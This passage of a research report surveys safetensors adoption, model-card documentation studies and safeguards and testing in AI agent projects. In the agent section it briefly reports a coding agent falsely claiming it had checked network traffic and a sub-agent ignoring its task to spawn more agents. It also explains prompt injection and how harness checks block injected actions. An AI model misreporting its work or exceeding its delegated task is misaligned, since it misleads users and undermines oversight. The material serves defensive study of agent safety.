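Repositories with only pickle files were 61% of those with any pickle files, but they received only about a fifth of the downloads. The other 1.7 billion downloads came from repositories that also had a safetensors copy, and nobody knows how many of those users loaded the pickle file. (Kellas and colleagues say that 21% of models were only in pickle, but 4,553 of 16,661 is 27%. Using 21% would lower the 61% to 47%.) The increase also partly reflects the site's growth, since the number of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads rose sevenfold during the study.

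Some of the pickle files contain training settings rather than the model. Kellas and colleagues found such files alongside versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that other developers had trained further and shared. A repository with such a file counts as containing pickle even if all the model's weights are in safetensors. The file can still run code, but most users have no reason to load it.

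The most recent figure is much lower, at 9.3%. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle in 929 of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 44.9% from a year earlier, because the earlier sample included models of all ages, many of them older than safetensors. Kellas and colleagues also judged formats by file extension alone, while Qin and colleagues checked the doubtful files and excluded 580 that didn't need pickle.

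The 9.3% is the better guide to what developers do now. Some of the other 90.7% use GGUF instead of safetensors. GGUF is designed for running language models efficiently and, like safetensors, stores data without instructions.

### How old models got a safe copy

Hugging Face has an online tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. A user enters a repository's address, and the tool makes the new file and opens a pull request to add it. Anyone can do this for any public model, so owners often receive pull requests they didn't ask for.

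*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,032 repositories created before September 2022 and last modified in 2024. Of the 418 commits that added safetensors files, 95.7% merged a pull request from the conversion tool. About 18 were made in other ways. The first, six days after the format's release, were by someone who had also worked on safetensors. After conversion, 394 repositories (98.7%) kept the old PyTorch file.

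These figures imply that about 39% of the sampled repositories accepted a conversion, but the share among old models in general must be lower. Merging a conversion counts as a modification, so a repository that nobody had touched since 2022 could enter the sample just because its owner merged a conversion in 2024. Of all 43,596 conversion pull requests collected, owners had merged only 13.9% and left 83.5% open.

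Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust the tool or the format. But few developers gave reasons, and only 27 of the pull requests had at least two comments from people. Many owners had probably stopped maintaining their models. The share of pull requests merged also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

To learn what developers thought of safetensors, the researchers read 418 posts and pull requests from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Many people asked how to load the files, and others had trouble installing the library or saving and converting models. The most serious complaint was that some models performed worse after conversion. Faulty conversion is a more likely cause than the format itself, which the researchers worry may damage models, because copying numbers shouldn't change them. For example, some models use the same table of numbers in two places,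 and safetensors handles these shared tables differently from PyTorch. A mistake in converting them could leave part of a model without its trained weights.

The study can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers chose the posts that best matched a search phrase and because people rarely post about files that load normally.

### Defaults, conversion and individual choice

Conversion explains only a small part of the spread. Owners merged about 6,100 conversion pull requests, on a site that had nearly a million model repositories in August 2024. In Kellas and colleagues' last measurement, 55% of the popular repositories had no pickle file, as did about 91% of the new repositories in Qin and colleagues' sample. Owners almost always kept the pickle file after a conversion, so most of these repositories probably used another format from the start.

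The main reason is probably that Hugging Face changed its Transformers library in stages. In June 2023, safetensors became a core dependency, according to *pypi transformers 4.30.0*, a copy of that version's release notes. Installing Transformers now also installed safetensors, and the library began to load a safetensors file whenever a repository had one. In November 2023, the library also began to save PyTorch models in the new format by default, though developers can still save in the old format by changing one setting, according to *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, the notes for that version. Hugging Face had waited to make this second change so that enough users would be able to open the new files.

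After that, a developer could adopt safetensors just by updating Transformers, perhaps without noticing. Using a fairness library takes much more work.

The evidence that the default caused the change is circumstantial. In Casey and colleagues' sample, most of the commits that added safetensors without the conversion tool came after November 2023, but there were only about 18 of them. Pickle's persistence in libraries with a different default is stronger evidence. Many of the pickle models that Kellas and colleagues tested came from specialized libraries such as flair, for text, and YOLO, for recognizing objects in images. Kellas and colleagues expect the formats to coexist, partly because frameworks have different defaults.

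Some developers may have chosen safetensors deliberately. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 in this format, and companies of that size presumably think about how they distribute their models. Speed also helped. EleutherAI says safetensors files load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, and one developer in a conversion thread wrote that speed mattered more than the precaution. To separate these causes, researchers could compare new models made with Transformers before and after November 2023, and make the same comparison for libraries that kept their old default.

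User demand seems to have contributed little to the spread of safetensors. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the most downloaded 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. Safetensors was more common in the top group, but the association was only 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.069 when they measured popularity by likes. Even this weak link may exist because large organizations both attract more downloads and use newer tools.

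A change to PyTorch's defaults worked less well. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default loads a pickle file only if every function it calls is on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch would no longer load by default. The developers of flair turned the protection off so that their users could keep loading existing models. Hugging Face avoided this conflict by changing how Transformers saved new models and still letting it open old ones.

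PyTorch may eventually change how it saves models as well. Safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says that the safetensors developers are working with the PyTorch team on using the format inside PyTorch. If safetensors becomes the default there, pickle should decline even in libraries whose developers don't change their code. Pickle probably won't disappear, because developers will still need a way to save architectures and unfinished training runs.

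## What model cards say and whether users act on them

Safetensors protects a user's computer while a model loads, but it doesn't address what the model is good for or how it fails. On Hugging Face, that information belongs in the model card, which developers publish with a model to describe its uses, training, evaluation and limitations. A warning on a card can prevent harm only if a user reads it and acts on it. Researchers have often counted what developers write on cards, but it is much harder to learn from public records whether users act on it.

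### What a model card should contain

Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. Developers mostly compared models by their scores on a whole test set, and the proposal asked them to report as well how a model performs for different groups of people and under different conditions. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, list its nine sections:

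- Model details: the version, date, type, licence and a contact.
- Intended use: the main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: groups of people, instruments and environments that may affect performance.
- Metrics: how the developers measured performance.
- Evaluation data: which data they tested on, and why.
- Training data: which data the model learned from, or at least how it was spread across groups.
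- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, foreseeable risks and what the developers did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know.

For the retrained loan model in the earlier example, a card that followed the proposal would give each group's error rate as well as the overall accuracy.

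Hugging Face offers a template for model cards, but it shows every model's README file under the label "Model Card" and, as Bhat and colleagues point out, doesn't check its contents. A one-sentence README therefore counts as a card in most of the studies below.

### The baseline from 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang, Rajani and colleagues, is the largest study of what model cards contain. On 1 October 2022 Hugging Face had 74,970 model repositories, and 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. Those 32,111 received 90.5% of all downloads, so most of the models without cards had few users.

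Liang and colleagues then searched the cards for keywords that indicate each section:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The 17.4% is a share of cards. As a share of all repositories, including those with no card, it is about 7.5%.

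Of the limitations sections that developers did write, 30% discussed the data, such as biases in the training text, and 27% discussed the model, such as the longest text it can process. Disclaimers appeared in 12% of the sections overall but in 89% of those on the top 100 cards. A typical disclaimer is that the model is "not intended for production", which may protect the developer but doesn't tell users how the model fails. Evaluation sections mostly gave overall scores, so even these cards seldom included what the model card proposal mainly asked for.

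Cards also became less balanced over time, as the share with a training section rose and the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell. The only other section to become more common was environmental impact. Of the 639 cards that had this section, 542 contained text matching the template of one of two automated training tools, which generate part of the card. The increase therefore came mostly from a default, as it probably did for safetensors.

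A limitations section would be harder to automate in the same way, because a training tool that can estimate carbon emissions can't detect that a model trained on biomedical text will do badly on news. Liang and colleagues cite a Hugging Face user study in which people found the limitations and uses sections the hardest to write. Reminders may help a little. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that reminds data scientists to fill in the card while they write their code, and the 16 people in their lab study thought more deliberately about ethical concerns when they had it.

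### What later counts found

Model cards have become more common. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found them in 66.4% of model repositories (2,012,244 of 3,030,698) in September 2026. They checked only that a README existed, and some of the increase may come from tools that generate README files.

Three newer studies looked at what the cards contain, with samples of different kinds:

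- For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded sentiment models, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked each card for 39 elements of Hugging Face's template and settled the labels by majority vote.
- For *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang scored 100 cards of varied models on 11 topics. Each topic was either detailed, only mentioned or absent.
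- For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 for safety-related keywords. (A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights.)

Wu and colleagues, whose comparison of popular and unpopular models also covered file formats, read a further 18 cards of popular models. The results are far apart:

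| Study | What counted | Share of models or cards |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Keywords for a limitations section | 17.4% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | Any information on bias, risks and limitations | 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | Safety-specific content, found by keyword | 75.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Keywords for intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 12 of 18 |

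The samples in this table differ too much to establish a rise from 17% to 75% in four years. Among the 1,207 sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues identified, the 100 most downloaded account for over 99.99% of downloads, so most of the 500 in their sample have hardly any users. Chae and colleagues' 500 are among the most used models on the site, and all but two have a card.

The keywords also inflate the 75.2%. Chae and colleagues based their list on a US government catalogue of AI risks, and it includes any word beginning with "capabilit" under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They report keywords from this category for 256 models, but many of those cards probably just describe the model's capabilities. The information security list includes "availability", and "bias" also matches the bias parameter of a neural network. Chae and colleagues observe that many safety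 sections give only general disclaimers, with no account of what the developers tested or how the model failed.

Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they analysed, with information on usage alone appearing under 97 of them. The keyword search by Liang and colleagues could easily have missed limitations sections with unusual titles, so their 17.4% may be somewhat low.

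Developers document how they built a model much more readily than where it shouldn't be used. The differences between topics within each study are more reliable than the absolute figures. Mamirov and colleagues found architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics in over 90% of cards, while information on safety evaluation and bias was less common and often superficial. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results, but fairness and user autonomy got much less attention. In Kadasi and colleagues' sample, 41% of the models had some information on training settings, and only 1% had any on out-of-scope uses.

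Some model cards omit information more basic than warnings. For 23% of the sentiment models, a user couldn't tell which output label meant positive and which meant negative.

Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of developers overstated their model's performance, but their evidence doesn't support this. Most cards didn't identify the test data, so the researchers compared each reported score with the model's score on other datasets. Models usually do worse on unfamiliar data, so a developer who reported an honest result would often have been counted in the 88%. The comparison is better evidence that a limitations section matters. On 1,000 Reddit comments that the researchers collected and labelled, the models' F1 scores (which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both false alarms and misses) averaged 0.41, compared with 0.74 on their cards.

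A use policy goes further than a warning by prohibiting certain uses. Chae and colleagues found one for 106 of their 500 models (21.2%). They didn't count Alibaba's Qwen models, another 19.2% of the sample, because the models' cards and licences don't mention Alibaba's usage policy. Someone who downloads a Qwen model from the hub could easily miss the policy.

These shares exclude the separate safety reports that companies publish for their leading closed models. Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the reports for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, which describe tests for deception, cyber risks and many other issues that hub cards rarely mention.

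### Mentions of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act might succeed where a template has not. It has required providers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those who don't since August 2026. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications, using data collected up to September 2026. Two people independently labelled each match, with a kappa of 0.91.

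They found 1,394 cards that mention the Act. Of these, 1,012 were model cards, or about one in every 2,000 model cards. Of these model cards, 955 included a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically in a sentence or a paragraph. Some developers wrote that their model complies, and others wrote that users in the EU are responsible for following the law. Few explained how they had complied. Across all card types, developers argued in nine cards that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One model's developer based this on a training-compute threshold that appears only in non-binding guidelines, not in the Act.

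These counts are weak evidence about compliance. A card can contain everything the Act requires without mentioning the Act, and free open-source models below the highest risk level are exempt from part of the documentation duty. Many of the three million repositories presumably hold small or specialized models that the duty doesn't cover. The researchers also excluded text that wasn't in English, which is a gap in a study of a European law. The counts do show that developers don't routinely use model cards to account for their legal duties.

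The Act has had some effect outside the cards. In one discussion thread, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said they had deprecated both models partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. Users have rarely tried to enforce the Act through these threads. Only 41 threads mentioned it, and 15 of those alleged a violation. One user opened ten of the 15, and others reported that user as spam in three of them.

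### An experiment with 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how much people use a model. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, spending about 40 minutes and an average of 597 words on each. The researchers added 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

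For comparison, they randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. Because some models have thousands of times more downloads than others, they divided each model's weekly downloads by its average from the three weeks before. A rise from 10 downloads to 12 and a rise from 10,000 to 12,000 both become a rise from 1.0 to 1.2.

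The method is called difference-in-differences. It fits this equation:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 P + \beta_3\,(T \times P)$$

Here $Y$ is a model's adjusted downloads, $T$ is 1 for models that received a new card and 0 for the others, and $P$ is 1 for the weeks after the change and 0 for the weeks before. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the change that happened without new cards, and $\beta_3$ is the extra change in the models that got them. With invented numbers:

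| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| No new card | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Both groups start at 1.00 because of the adjustment, so $\beta_0 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 0$. Downloads rose by 5% in the group without new cards, so $\beta_2 = 0.05$. The estimated effect of the cards is $\beta_3 = 0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$, or 15% of earlier downloads. This estimate is right only if downloads in the group with new cards would also have grown by 5% without them.

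The real results differed sharply between the two batches:

| Batch | Models with new cards | Their change in downloads (95% interval) | Change in the comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | Not significant (p = 0.30) |

In the first batch, $\beta_3$ is about −0.2 percentage points, which shows no sign of an effect. In the second, the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.01). However, the 29.0% is the growth in the models with new cards, and the effect is that figure minus any change in the comparison models.

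Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. A holiday should also reduce downloads of the comparison models, which were included to account for such outside influences, but those downloads rose in the first batch.

The study doesn't combine the batches, and the combined estimate depends heavily on how they are weighted. Weighting every model equally gives an average rise in downloads of about 12% across the 42 models, while weighting each batch by the precision of its estimate gives about 3%. Neither figure subtracts the growth of the comparison models. The second batch has only 16 models, so one model whose downloads happened to triple would add 12.5 points to that batch's average. The experiment is the best evidence available here on cause and effect, but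 it doesn't establish whether a new card increases downloads.

### Why studies disagree about popularity

Several studies have found that popular models have better documentation. Wu and colleagues measured popularity by downloads and found a median card length of 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. The two groups overlap a lot. If you picked one model from each at random, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time.

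Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 check cards for five typical sections and combined the result with a count of the available metadata to score each model. Among 15,000 models, the 1,000 most popular scored significantly higher than the 1,000 least popular. They call this a strong correlation, but they compared only these two groups. Kadasi and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation of 0.619 between a model's download rank and the share of template elements with full information.

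Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of governance-related keywords in a model card and the model's downloads. They tried several kinds of curve, and each accounted for less than 1% of the variation ($R^2 < 0.01$). For comparison, Kadasi and colleagues' correlation of 0.619 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.38, although they used ranks rather than raw numbers.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. A long card with code examples, training settings and benchmark scores would do well in the first three studies even if it had no warnings. Those studies would give poor results for a short card with a pasted list of prohibited uses, although it would do well in the keyword count. In Wu and colleagues' data, the number of code examples separated popular from unpopular models almost as well as card length did.

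The range of models also matters. Kadasi and colleagues compared a few heavily used models with hundreds that almost nobody downloads, and people rarely document experiments they have forgotten. Chae and colleagues sampled only popular models, so their study lacks this contrast. The difference in range can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues' figures imply that 39% of the top 100 cards had a limitations section, compared with about 20% of the next 900.

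The model's developer probably explains more. Chae and colleagues found that cards resemble others from the same developer. Meta's and Google's cards contain many of the keywords and Qwen's contain few, yet all three developers' models are widely used. The noisy keywords would also weaken any real link, because if half the matches have nothing to do with safety, the count poorly measures how much a developer wrote about it.

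None of the studies shows that documentation makes a model popular. Kadasi and colleagues note that the developers of a popular model may put more work into its card, and a large company can afford both good models and people to document them. Chae and colleagues' result, the most relevant to safety, gives developers no reason to expect more downloads from writing more about risks.

### What downloads can't show

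A program can download a model without anyone opening its page. Bhat and colleagues report that the language model BERT had more than 22 million downloads a month in 2022. Many of these were probably automated, such as those by applications that fetch the model whenever they start. Wu and colleagues warn that download counts include such requests. Likes require a person to click, but they indicate approval of the model and don't show that anyone read the card.

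Even an exact count of downloads by people would not show whether a warning worked. Suppose a card states that a model is not a diagnostic tool. A hospital developer who heeds the warning may choose another model, so the download never happens. The developer may also download the model and have a doctor check every result, which adds the same one download as ignoring the warning. If the cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment had put some people off for good reasons, the lost downloads would have looked like a failure.

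Code that uses the models would be better evidence of whether users act on model cards. Jones and colleagues worked with a dataset that links 28,575 GitHub projects to the models they depend on. A researcher could pick models whose cards rule out a particular use, read the projects that load them, and count how many use them that way anyway. Repeating the count for similar models without the warning would show whether the warning made a difference. This would still miss private code and people who decided not to use a model after reading its card.

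A review by Jones and colleagues of 18 studies on how developers reuse models from Hugging Face provides some second-hand evidence of what people consult. Engineers interviewed by Jiang and colleagues said they chose models by architecture, performance, reproducibility and portability. Popularity mattered more to them than maintenance or quality. Other studies in the review, based on surveys and case studies, concluded that documentation quality affects the choice. The review's summary of these findings doesn't mention limitations or risks.

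This fits what developers write in model cards, which usually include the training details, benchmark scores and code examples that help someone decide whether a model will work for them. Puhlfürß and colleagues' ten cards included five from models that were trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, and three of those five had no risk assessment. The sample is tiny, but the omission evidently didn't keep users away from those three models.

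## Safeguards and tests in AI agent projects

The language model in an AI agent only produces text. The code around it, called the agent harness, interprets that text and carries out the actions. Developers can therefore write a limit into code that runs every time the model tries to act, and don't have to rely on warnings like those on model cards. A safeguard is a mechanism that limits, checks or records what the model does. Many agent projects are public, so researchers can count their safeguards and see whether developers test them.

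### From the model's output to an action

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the model picks a folder of old build files to delete. The harness has already sent the model the request, along with descriptions of the tools it can use, such as one for reading files and one for running commands. In a careful harness, the deletion then goes through five steps:

1. The model replies with a request to use the command tool and gives the command `rm -r build/old`.
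2. The harness parses the reply. It finds the tool's name and the command, and checks that the tool exists and that the command is a piece of text.
3. The harness compares the command with its permission rules. These might allow reading, refuse anything outside the project folder, and require approval for deletions. The harness therefore shows the user the command and waits.
4. If the user approves, the harness runs the command in a sandbox, a restricted environment that can reach the project's files but not the rest of the machine.
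5. The harness removes any passwords or access keys from the output and sends the rest back to the model, which requests another action or reports that it has finished.

A simpler harness might skip the third and fourth steps and run every action the model outputs. That is risky even if the model is normally safe, because agents read web pages, files and messages that other people wrote. Some of these may contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. If the model follows such an instruction, a harness with those steps can still block the action, provided its rules cover it.

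### Bugs between the model and the harness

In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular reply and the harness handles it badly. They collected 32,373 issues from two coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) and two toolkits for building agents (LangChain and CrewAI). After filtering, they read 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion to analyse and found 255 bugs of this kind (8.4%).

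In one case, the model in Gemini CLI wrote a valid commit message that contained backticks. The harness passed the message through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell treats anything between backticks as another command, so part of the message disappeared.

In 108 of the 255 bugs, the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result with no error message. One user found that Codex had claimed to check a website's network traffic in a browser, although it lacked the necessary tools and the harness had no record of their use. Silent errors are probably undercounted, since users can only report the ones they notice.

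The most common trigger was a model failing to follow its instructions, which accounted for 67 bugs, 54 of them silent. A working permission check in the harness applies even when the model doesn't follow the rules in its prompt or instruction file.

### Safeguards in 157 projects

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for safeguards in 157 agent projects on GitHub. They searched for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", added projects from curated lists, and kept those with at least 100 stars in May 2026. Each project also had to use a language model, include a program to run or install, and let the model take actions such as running commands or controlling a browser. Nearly half of the projects are for software development. Most of the others are personal assistants, research agents and browser agents.

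The researchers examined each project's code, documentation, settings and tests, and recorded what they found in four layers:

- Execution surfaces are the routes by which an agent can act, such as commands, files, web browsers and plugins.
- Safeguards include approval, sandboxing, permission rules and the handling of secrets.
- Testing artifacts are tests, benchmarks and simulated attacks.
- Risk scenarios are chains of ordinary steps that could end badly, such as a stored password that finds its way into a tool's output. Dai and colleagues treat these as situations to review and don't claim that they are confirmed vulnerabilities.

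In 148 of the projects, the model can cause commands to run. Most of these have safeguards:

| Safeguard | Projects | Share of the 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorization | 137 | 92.6% |
| Sandboxing or other isolation | 103 | 69.6% |
| Permission rules | 98 | 66.2% |
| Secret handling | 94 | 63.5% |

The shares are almost the same for other routes. For example, sandboxing appears in 69.9% of the projects with file access and 69.0% of those with stored credentials. This suggests the researchers counted a safeguard if it existed anywhere in the project, whether or not it covered that route. A project that asks for approval before running a command, but not before submitting a form in a browser, would then be counted as having approval for both.

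Of the 157 projects, 152 have several routes to similar powers. Dai and colleagues also saw a risk in 123 projects that an action checked in normal use might be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one.

The approval category is also broad. For example, it includes Cherry Studio, which requires a credential from any program that uses its local interface. This controls who can use the agent but doesn't require a person to approve the model's actions. The share of projects in which someone approves risky actions is therefore probably below 92.6%.

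The main limitation is that these labels record whether a safeguard is present, not whether it is effective. A sandbox setting in a repository shows that the developers wrote one, but not that the sandbox works or that users turn it on. Dai and colleagues state this limitation. They also didn't calculate how often reviewers agreed, because the categories changed during the work.

### Tests in the same projects

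The researchers also counted how many of the 157 projects had each kind of test:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share of the 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests for injected instructions, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Conventional tests check ordinary functions, such as whether the program saves a user's settings, while security and safety tests check that the program stays within its limits. For example, Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to check that it blocks prohibited sites and removes password fields from its copy of a page.

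A project needs only one such test to count toward the 60.5%, so the figure doesn't mean that security testing is thorough. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, cite a study of open-source agents in which only 7% to 8% of individual tests covered security, performance or similar requirements. Both figures can be true if most projects have a few security tests among many others.

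The 5.1% is approximate because the boundary between the third and fourth categories in the table isn't sharp, and the third also includes some simulated attacks. A test that the agent can't open a prohibited site also checks a limit on what an injected instruction could achieve, even if the test's author never thought about injection. Some tests in the fourth category, meanwhile, cover only the harness. One project checks that its harness puts the system's instructions ahead of the user's and rejects malformed file paths. These checks are useful, but they don't test whether the model would obey an injected instruction.

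Dai and colleagues recorded a path from untrusted content to an action in 45 projects, and 44 of these had no attack tests (the fourth category). The count of 45 is almost certainly too low. The agent can use a browser in 119 projects, and most web pages contain text from strangers. The count also excludes seven of the eight projects with attack tests, although their developers evidently saw a risk. Far more than 44 projects probably need attack tests and lack them.

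### How many faults the tests catch

Judging how good the tests are requires running them, which Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) did for ten widely used agents in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*. They focused on model-dependent code, which is harness code that uses a value from the model's output, directly or through other variables, or that runs only if the output meets some condition. In the deletion example, this includes the code that parses, checks and runs the command, but not the code that loads the user's settings at startup. On average, model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches in these agents.

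Besides coverage, the researchers measured the mutation score. They planted small faults in the code one at a time, and the score is the share of these faults that made at least one test fail.

Suppose a harness may delete a folder only if the user has approved the deletion and the folder is inside the project. The rule is a single line, `allowed = approved and inside_project`. Test 1 checks that the harness allows deletion when the user has approved it and the folder is inside the project. Test 2 checks that the harness blocks deletion when the folder is inside the project but the user has not approved it.

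| Planted fault | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "and" becomes "or" | Misses it | Catches it |
| "approved" becomes "not approved" | Catches it | Catches it |
| "inside_project" becomes "not inside_project" | Catches it | Misses it |
| The rule always allows deletion | Misses it | Catches it |

With only test 1, line coverage is 100% but the mutation score is 2/4, or 50%. Both faults it misses would let the agent delete a folder without approval. With both tests, the mutation score is 100%.

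The ten agents differed enormously:

| Agent | Main language | Line coverage of model-dependent code | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | TypeScript | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | TypeScript | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | TypeScript | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Python and TypeScript | 55% | 42% |
| Aider | Python | 54% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | Python | 45% | 24% |
| Browser Use | Python | 28% | 25% |
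| PR-Agent | Python | 27% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Python | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | Python | 5% | 4% |
| Mean | | 44% | 34% |

RD-Agent has a working test suite, but its tests run only 5% of the code that handles the model's output. A count like Dai and colleagues' would still include it among the projects with conventional tests.

The three TypeScript agents have a mean mutation score of 62%, and the other seven have a mean of 22%. Xiong and colleagues used different programs to plant faults in the two languages, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. But coverage shows a similar gap (73% and 32%), so the different programs can't be the whole explanation.

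About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% went undetected even though a test ran the faulty code. Tests therefore caught more than half of the faults they reached, and most of the missed faults were in untested code.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that model-dependent code gets too little attention, and the same is true of the rest of the code. Mean line coverage for whole projects was only slightly higher, at 49%, and mean branch coverage was lower, at 37% compared with 41% for model-dependent code. Developers seem to test model-dependent code about as lightly as everything else, although mistakes in it can lead an agent to act on a bad reply from the model.

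### Which decisions developers test

Xiong and colleagues also examined a random sample of 700 decision points in model-dependent code. They counted a decision point as fully covered if the tests ran all of its possible outcomes.

| Type of decision | Fully covered |
|---|---|
| Policy checks | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Handling of tool requests | 63 of 165 (38%) |
| Error recovery | 9 of 51 (18%) |
| Orchestration | 14 of 98 (14%) |
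| All decisions in the sample | 26% |

Orchestration is the code that coordinates an agent's steps and divides work among several agents. The policy checks come from a separate classification, so some may also appear in other rows.

Tool requests are easier to test than orchestration because they have a defined format, and a developer can list valid and invalid examples. Orchestration depends on what has already happened in a run, so a test must first recreate that history. One of the Codex bugs that Chen and colleagues describe occurred in orchestration. An agent handed a task to a second agent, which ignored it and tried to create more agents.

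It is encouraging that policy checks are the best covered, at 50%, but with only 30 cases the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these checks are easy to cover because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that always answers yes or always answers no. Such a test shows whether the harness obeys the policy, but not whether the real policy would have given the right answer.

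### Bugs that generated tests found

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a tool that uses a language model to write tests for model-dependent code. It guides the model to set up the data and conditions that each part of the harness expects. They ran it on 100 functions from each codebase and checked the failures by hand.

The tests exposed 122 bugs, 88 of them new. The researchers couldn't report 11 of the new bugs because Roo Code had archived its repository. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77. The whole search cost about $82.

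The same functions probably contain many more bugs. In a separate trial on 250 past bugs, HarnessTester's tests revealed only 43 (17%), even though it was given the location of each faulty piece of code. The existing test generators revealed 2.

Many of the bugs may have little to do with safety, but one in Browser Use clearly does. When the agent saves a history of its actions, a filter is supposed to hide passwords and keys. A generated test put a secret in a list inside another list, and the filter missed it, so the saved file contained the secret in readable form. Dai and colleagues had correctly cited Browser Use as an example of a project that filters sensitive data and tests the filtering, but the secret could still leak. The developers have since fixed the bug.

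### Why developers build safeguards and don't test them

The gap exists partly because a model's behaviour is hard to test. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can give different answers to the same request, that several answers may be acceptable, and that realistic attacks are hard to construct systematically. Rare failures also take many runs to find. If a model obeys a certain injected instruction in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance that 20 runs will show no failure, since $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. A developer would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and few projects can do that many for every change to the code.

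A developer can test the harness without running the model. The test supplies a scripted reply that requests a forbidden action and checks that the harness refuses it. This works the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a similar method that combines scripted replies with recorded traces of what the agent did. Its case studies suggest that the method helps developers find the cause of a failure faster, but they are qualitative.

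Many safeguards may lack tests because the tests take work to set up. The unpredictability of models doesn't explain the gap. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable fake models, scripted conversations and imitation servers, and Xiong and colleagues credit these for its high coverage. OpenClaw's tests also use many stand-ins, but its developers built them case by case, which makes code deep inside the harness harder to reach.

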